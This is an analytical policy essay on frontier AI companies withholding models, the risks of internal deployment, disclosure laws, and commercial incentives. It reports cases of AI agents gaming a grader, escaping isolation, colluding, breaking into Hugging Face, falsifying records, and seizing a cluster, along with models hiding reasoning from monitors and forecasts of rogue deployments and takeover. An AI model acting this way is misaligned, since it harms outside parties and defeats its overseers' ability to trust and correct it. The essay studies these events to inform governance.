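Withholding a model from the public does not entirely prevent misuse. Delaney and colleagues point out that employees may have versions of a model without the usual safeguards, and could use them for an attack or steal the weights. Access can also leak by accident, as it did in July 2025, when a US government employee exposed at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025).

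A model used inside an AI company can also do damage that a customer's chatbot cannot. It may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the tests meant to catch its faults. If it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could corrupt the next model's training data, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

A company can gain a hidden lead by using a withheld model to build a better one. Delaney and Acharya argue that companies have a strong incentive to do this, because selling a model that speeds up research would also speed up their competitors' research. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That doesn't necessarily make research four times faster, because experiments also take computing power and time.

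A delay of a given length hides more progress from the public when models are improving faster. When Anthropic's models were gaining 16.4 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-month delay would have left the public about 8 points behind. At 43.6 points a year, the slower of the two estimates for Mythos Preview, the same delay would leave the public about 22 points behind, which is more than the difference between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

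### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of repaired software flaws, to measure the hacking skills of several models running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they overcame both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected partners had been using since June, played a smaller part.

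| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training runs find ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
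| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alarm |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

METR, the evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

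Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The attack was unnecessary, because most of the agents already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly predicted that the program would reject them.

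Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A company that relies on such records to supervise a model therefore needs an independent way to check them.

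The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In a separate test, another unreleased model gave itself administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

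Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a forecast, but the incident shows that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company.

### Why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop it

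OpenAI had better protections for its public products than for this test. In an evaluation it built afterwards, the model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

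Those figures suggest that much of the danger was avoidable, although they come from OpenAI, which had the benefit of hindsight. They also suggest that a model can be more dangerous before release than the version customers receive. A developer may have good reasons to test a model without safeguards, but it then has to contain that more dangerous version.

OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more common before the tests, during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded them. Some staff who saw early signs did not understand how serious they were, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about them.

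OpenAI responded by quarantining the research model's weights, isolating its test systems more strictly and delaying major training runs. It now requires monitoring whenever it gives a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. At the end of August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, was still on hold.

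METR could check only part of this account. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the earlier training incidents, the later takeover of OpenAI's systems and the company's remedies. Three investigators spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the report noted any important removals. The findings about what the agents under investigation did are therefore better supported than OpenAI's assurances about what it has since fixed.

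### Whether other companies have the same problem

Before the attack, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such a deployment hard to shut down, in METR's judgment, but it expected this to change within months.

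Later events were consistent with that assessment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without permission, but most of their activity ended when their test runs did. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

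In one less serious failure, an OpenAI model built to work for long periods was told to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them on a public website, where other researchers adopted its technique. The model's persistence made it useful but also harder to contain. OpenAI noted that earlier models had given up.

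Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The company was less confident in its judgement of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The report also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic still said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

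### What employees told Axios

By November, some people close to Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the newest models could ever be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests.

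The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed. One option under debate was to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally, and another was to stop training them altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

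Anonymous testimony can reveal a dispute that employees could lose their jobs for discussing openly. Neither company denied the dispute in its reply, and Anthropic rejected the main assumption behind keeping models for internal use. But testimony from two dozen people cannot show how common a view is among a company's staff, especially since the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

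The sources' technical claims need other evidence. It is easy to accept that unreleased models are well ahead, because an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone with the training can check a proof. It is harder to assess the sources' claim that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" for human monitors. OpenAI's published findings about cheating by an older model make this claim more plausible, but an outsider would need access to the new models to confirm it. The sources' prediction that executives will choose profit is a judgement about character, and having more sources does not prove it.

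### The argument against delaying release

If internal use is dangerous, withholding a model only from the public may be the wrong precaution. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument's premise is that a developer uses a new model for research, and builds a stronger one with its help, before the public has access to either. This is well supported. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before anyone else did, and they use Model 2 to generate data.

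The essay then argues that the model doing the research will shape the goals of its successor. If the first model is misaligned, a safety check just before the successor's release may come too late, because by then the successor might be able to look safe, influence the release decision or escape. This argument concerns a model that has fully automated AI research, and no company had reported having one by November. The premise already applies in a milder form, since a model that writes training data can pass on its faults without planning to, though how often this happens is unknown.

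Another premise is that release informs the public. Legislators and citizens can judge a technology better when they can use it, and a long delay followed by a sudden jump in available capability gives them less time to adapt. A written announcement can also inform people to some extent, as it did the European finance ministers who met to discuss Mythos Preview.

Public release also exposes faults, as OpenAI found with its API, because it involves more users than any internal test. Limited internal use can expose them too, and OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model this way, while it could still pause access. But the attack on Hugging Face shows the weakness of relying on the developer alone, because Hugging Face announced the breach three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

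The last premise is that releasing a model spreads benefits and power. Outside researchers can study a public model and use it in safety work, and the developer loses some of its advantage over everyone else. According to the essay, giving access only to selected partners is a poor substitute for public release. That is true for improving public understanding but less true for improving security, as Project Glasswing showed.

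The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that the largest drawback of release is plausibly that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own AI research or train on its answers. Developers can block some of this, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable. But a release meant to narrow one company's lead could still make the whole industry move faster.

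### Irreversible harm and time for testing

The main reason to delay a public release is that a company can release a model later but cannot undo some of the harm the model might cause, such as an epidemic. The essay answers that Mythos-level models pose little risk of catastrophe and that refusals can limit biological misuse without hurting many defenders. This assumes the refusals work. Anthropic built stronger safeguards in the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so the delay was useful in this case.

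Internal use can also do irreversible harm. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and it may not be able to trace every effect of corrupted training data on later models. Delaying public release protects people best when the developer uses the time to test the model and repair its safeguards. If the developer instead uses the untested model to build a successor, the delay reduces misuse but increases the risks of weight theft and corrupted training data.

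The gap between internal and public models can also give defenders a head start, which Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer". The essay describes the same gap mainly as a threat. Both views can be right, because the effect depends on whether people outside the company share in the model's benefits while they wait for its release.

### Reporting unreleased models

A public release gives outsiders something to examine, but internal use produces no comparable signal, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Some laws now require developers to report on internal use. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must also send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default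 every three months. Delaney and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, and that the EU's code of practice asks companies to describe how they use a model to develop other models.

This partly answers the essay's complaint that laws such as SB 53 delay release but do not restrict internal use. But neither state law sets a minimum standard for safeguards. The public may also learn little about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests, and that companies can have trade secrets removed even from the versions legislators see. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines are of little help if a company does not recognise an incident it has seen, as happened at OpenAI in May.

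Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose more specific disclosures:

- how an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, and what share of the company's computing it uses
- which tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
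- which safeguards apply to it, and how the company has tried to defeat them
- who may use it, which uses the company forbids, and what happens when it misbehaves

These facts would let outsiders estimate how large a company's hidden lead is and how much damage a misaligned model could do. But disclosure could also reveal research plans, show a misaligned model how the company monitors it, or push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted auditors.

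American legislators and campaigners have taken up the idea. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models.

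### Outside testing before internal use

A company's reports depend on what it knows and chooses to say. Outside testers can check them and find faults the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

To prevent harm during internal use, such testing has to start before staff give a model broad access to company systems. METR designed its industry assessment to be repeated at intervals rather than triggered by a release. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and favors releasing the most capable models before companies use them for AI research.

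Voluntary testing leaves the company in control. In METR's pilot, any participant could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies it assesses. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a stronger arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also asked for deeper access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to have experiments run that remove parts of the data to find the cause of the behaviour.

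Testing alone does not remove the danger, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Outside testers need the same strict isolation and monitoring as the company's own staff. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) as saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He favours broad access to AI for every defender. He has a commercial interest in that view because his company's business is sharing AI models, but its experience supports at least his point about secrecy.

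### Narrow products built on a withheld model

A company can also let the public benefit from a model without letting anyone prompt it freely. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) describes this option, in which the company would offer products for business, science and other fields. Anthropic's Claude Security already works in a similar way.

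Selling a product that gives customers only selected results from a withheld model spreads some of the benefits and gives outsiders few chances to misuse the model. It exposes fewer faults than a general release, because customers cannot explore how the model behaves. The developer also remains free to use the full model for its own research. A drug company might receive a promising molecule while the developer used the same model, with far wider access, to write the training code for the model's successor. The developer would still need safeguards against harmful behavior by the model during internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse of the product by customers.

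## Commercial incentives to release and to hold back

A developer that holds a model back loses sales, while most of the harm this prevents would have fallen on other people. A company can therefore profit from a release that leaves society worse off. It can also profit from restricting access when a wider release would be better for society, because customers may pay more for a model their own competitors cannot use.

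### Profit and the harm that falls on others

Commey's paper mainly compares release policies by their effects on society, but it also gives a formula for what a private company would try to maximise:

company's payoff = profit − χ × harm

The variable χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the company bears, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. It ranges from 0 (none of the harm) to 1 (all of it).

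Suppose a company can either release a model now, earning 10 and causing harm of 12, or delay until it has better safeguards, earning 6 and causing harm of 4.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Payoff from releasing now | Payoff from delaying | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Release |
| A quarter | 7 | 5 | Release |
| Half | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 3 | Delay |
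| All | −2 | 2 | Delay |

The two payoffs are equal when 10 − 12χ = 6 − 4χ, which gives χ = ½, so the company prefers to release now whenever it bears less than half of the harm. Society bears all of the harm. If only profit and harm mattered, immediate release would leave society 2 worse off and delay would leave it 2 better off. But users often gain more from a model than they pay for it. If immediate release gave users an extra benefit of 5, it would be better for society than delay.

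Courts can increase a company's share of the losses it causes by making it compensate victims. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that adds safeguards and later weakens them can hardly argue that it did not foresee the danger. The paper also describes a person who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company might similarly be unable to excuse itself by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. However, no company can pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

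Insurance can discourage or encourage risky releases. An insurer that charges more for a risky release makes the company pay now for a possible future loss. Charging every developer the same would make risky releases more attractive, because the insurer would cover harm that the company would otherwise have paid for.

Reputation matters only if people can trace the harm to the company. Tracing it is often difficult in cybersecurity, where some attackers access commercial models through illegal resellers.

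Regulators can add a penalty. In the example, a company that bears a quarter of the harm gains 2 by releasing now, so an expected fine of more than 2 would make it wait. If regulators caught only one violation in five, the fine would have to be more than 10. California's maximum fine is far too small to make a leading developer wait. A suspension like the one that took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days costs far more, but it encourages caution only if governments reserve it for dangerous releases.

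A rival's release makes waiting less profitable. If the rival takes customers and the company would now earn only 3 by delaying, it prefers to release unless it bears more than seven-eighths of the harm. The rival's model may also give criminals much of what they wanted. If that halves the harm the company would add, whether it releases now or delays, the company would release even if it had to pay for all of that harm. Release would also be better for society, given what the rival had already done, although it might have been better still if both companies had waited.

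Commey argues that private companies can restrict their models too much. Controlled access protects a company's subscription income, its users' dependence and its usage data, even if the restriction gives defenders no useful time. A developer can also be too open, for example by publishing weights to undercut a competitor's product while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits when many people adopt its Llama models. A company's choice to open or close a model is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the model is.

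### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

A public promise can discourage a company from releasing a risky model, because the company would lose trust by breaking it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a promise, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

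Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. For example, protecting model weights from theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a limit if the others did but would lose by accepting it alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before it had ever had to pause to keep it.

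Anthropic (2026) also said the old policy had been hard to apply. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain evidence made a weak case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

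Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analyse the change for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Without those consequences, the company can describe the risk more honestly. This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own promise applies, but it does not show that the promise was a mistake, because an outside judge could have removed the same temptation.

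The promise had also been weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy. But he concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

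Critics called the change a broken promise. Some said employees had personally assured them that the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions partly on that basis. The charge fairly describes what Anthropic let people believe, but it fits the policy's text less well. The change also gives people less reason to rely on the company's newer promises, since it could withdraw those too if keeping them became expensive.

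Williams and Freund weigh three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they warn that releases with unacceptable risks are now more likely, and that a report admitting high risk would alarm the public much less than a pause would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the additional reporting.

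Critics add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes further in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He blames the AI companies for the race, saying they spent years stalling laws that would have bound all of them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

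The old policy did lead Anthropic to accept some burdens. To meet its requirements for models that might help with biological weapons, the company built classifiers and deployed them in 2025. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. The company describes the burden as reasonable. Anthropic therefore changed its behaviour to keep its promises when the burden was manageable, but withdrew the one that might have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

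### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

Anthropic replaced the general promise with three promises that depend on what its competitors do. All three remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
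| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here describes a model that reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Even for such a model, the first promise may rarely apply. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, and a lead that short would give Anthropic little reason to delay. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive developer would release Anthropic from it. The third applies more often, but by definition it places no greater burden on Anthropic than a rival has already accepted.

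### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor does

Other developers besides Anthropic also made their safeguards depend on their rivals. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm that the release meets this description and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

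A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies might both fall below that threshold, because an attacker could use either one.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. According to Williams and colleagues, this is true only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at planning and the other at writing code.

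The reasoning mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot's bad medical advice harms one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional users. Likewise, two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control carry nearly twice the risk of one.

A company also has to know what its competitor has done, but it may have only advertising to judge the competitor's model by, and safeguards are often secret. Under commercial pressure, it has reason to overestimate the rival model's ability and underestimate its safeguards, since both mistakes would let it relax its own safeguards.

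Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could then erode. In a race to the bottom, one developer drops a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers. Developers could also relax their safeguards one after another, which is slower and harder to notice. If six companies each raise the total risk by 5%, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 34%. OpenAI's condition that it keep stronger safeguards than the weakest developer would not prevent this, since OpenAI could remain slightly better while both got worse.

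Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes. A regulator sets a minimum that does not fall when one company fails to meet it. Without such a minimum, clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone.

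### Whether danger sells

These clauses would make every company's promises fragile if restraint always lost money, but some people argue that restraint is profitable. The most cynical version of this argument is that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, because the company is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Critics made this charge against OpenAI over GPT-2 and against Anthropic over Mythos Preview.

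Economists usually find a claim more credible if it would be expensive to make falsely. By that standard, a warning alone is worth little, but a long and costly restriction makes it more credible. A company that only wanted publicity could have stopped at the warning, but Anthropic also held Mythos-level models back from the public for nine weeks and then released Fable 5 with safeguards that frustrated paying customers.

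Some of the publicity was also unplanned. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the public first learned of the model through a data leak in March. Anthropic's description of the model in April as a "step change" was certainly promotional, but the independent tests soon supported it.

Fortune also notes that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to have its best product on the market. The timing fits that motive but does not prove it, since a listing and a major launch both take a long time to prepare.

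Commercial pressure is easier to see in how Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* states that the company accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model safely as soon as possible. This let Anthropic start earning from most customers at once, while biologists and security professionals had to wait. Commercial pressure may not have made the release more dangerous, but it did affect which customers the safeguards burdened.

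### Prices and computing capacity

Restricting access to a model could also be profitable, because buyers might pay more for a model they know their competitors cannot get. According to LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, Mythos Preview cost five times as much as the generally available Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below shows the cost of a hypothetical job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

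| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anyone | $5 | $25 | $10 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | $25 | $125 | $50 |
| Fable 5, June | Anyone | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Mythos 5, June | Selected organisations | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Vetted organisations | $10 | $50 | $20 |
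| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 | $16 |

The price of Mythos-level ability fell by 60% when Anthropic began selling it to the public. Other prices suggest that scarcity had not kept the price up, though the drop alone would fit that explanation. Selected customers paid no more for Mythos 5, which was unavailable to the public, than everyone paid for Fable 5. Anthropic's price list for Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also show no sign of a growing premium. If Anthropic profited from exclusivity after June, it did not do so by charging more per token.

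The high price in April may instead reflect the cost of running the model. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos API Pricing*, a vendor's article based on a leaked draft, reports that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release. This evidence is second-hand, but Anthropic's behaviour in June supports it. The company included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks, planned to charge separately for it after that, and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity.

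Limited computing capacity therefore probably contributed to the restricted launch. But it does not explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain critical software, why it built safeguards against hacking, or why vetted access continued after the same underlying model went on general sale. If capacity had been the only concern, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to whoever would pay most.

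How much Anthropic gave up by not selling Mythos Preview more widely depends on whether it had spare computing capacity. If all its computers were already in use for paying customers, selling more of the model would have meant selling less of something else. The company would then have lost only the difference in profit, which could have been small.

### What the restricted months cost

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing participants $100 million in credits for using the model, or roughly $2 million each if spread evenly over about 50 organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because they were valued at its own prices and computing is only part of those prices. They were a real contribution to defence, but they also resembled a free trial, because many of the recipients were potential customers.

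Anthropic's lost sales are harder to estimate. At its February rate of $2.5 billion a year, Claude Code would have earned about $430 million in nine weeks. If a Mythos-level model would have raised that by a fifth, the delay cost roughly $87 million in sales of that product, before computing costs. The one-fifth figure is invented, so the result indicates only the rough scale.

Total revenue for April to June could not show whether withholding Mythos helped or hurt Anthropic's business, because the company sold its Opus models throughout. Revenue could have risen because customers were already using more agents, or because publicity about Mythos drew them to models they could buy. Market share has the same problem. A useful measure would count the customers who left because they could not buy Mythos and those who came because of its reputation.

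Anthropic clearly gave up time. OpenAI was selling the comparable GPT-5.5 by the end of April, more than five weeks before Fable 5 came out. A nine-week delay can therefore use up a company's whole lead. OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in August, when it paused some training and held Astra back for several weeks. Both companies gave up something measurable, but only for a short time, and neither abandoned its product.

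Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, which Amodei says means giving up significant short-term revenue. The restriction is based on who the customer is and applies even to models that anyone else can buy. It also fits Anthropic's view that authoritarian states should not lead in AI, so it is better evidence that the company will lose money for its principles than that it will withhold a dangerous capability.

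### Trust and the race to the top

A reputation for caution could bring in more money than it costs. Williams and colleagues mention a possible "trust premium", in which careful companies attract customers, partners and talented staff more easily. Such companies may also be better prepared for regulation and have more influence over it.

A developer that restricts how its models are used can lose some customers, perhaps quickly to a competitor, and win others. After Anthropic refused to allow the US military to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department stopped using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Those downloads may not make up for the loss of a government customer, and people may have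 admired Anthropic's defiance of the government more than its caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic demonstrates a responsible practice, and competitors adopt it because they want the same staff, customers and good press. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

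This mechanism is plausible because a few researchers are very valuable to AI companies. It also requires Anthropic to give up an advantage when a competitor adopts its safety methods. But the account comes from Anthropic's CEO, who does not say what the competitors changed.

Published policies provide better evidence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks.

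Anthropic may not have caused all of this. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* suggests that large companies facing the same pressure from regulators might have written similar policies anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it had probably started work before the announcement, because a week is very little time to train a specialised model and decide who may use it.

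Publishing a framework also costs less than delaying a product. The race to the top has clearly spread frameworks and has probably spread some safeguards, such as classifiers for biological weapons. There is much less evidence that it makes competitors accept large losses. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which suggests that it did not expect competitors to accept such losses. Companies can also copy each other's weaker commitments, which is why GovAI's researchers worry that others will follow Anthropic's withdrawal.

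Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its competitors if it leads, but that leading speeds up the technology it wants to make safe. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Testing the second claim would require knowing how fast and how carefully other companies would have moved without Anthropic. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic's practices as it becomes a stronger competitor for their customers.

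### Going public

By the autumn, the leading companies were under even more commercial pressure not to delay releases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new leading models between September and November, and Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 within about two months. A delay as long as the one before Fable 5 could have taken up most of a model's time as its company's newest product.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, on 26 October, added the prospect of outside shareholders. Shareholders usually want higher profits, and they can vote out directors who give them up. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes an arrangement that gives them almost no such power:

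- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock.
- A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.
- The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

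In terms of Commey's formula, this lets Anthropic's leaders act as if the company bore more of the harm than it does. They could delay a profitable model without losing a shareholder vote, but the structure doesn't require them to. Shareholders who wanted more caution would be as powerless as those who wanted less.

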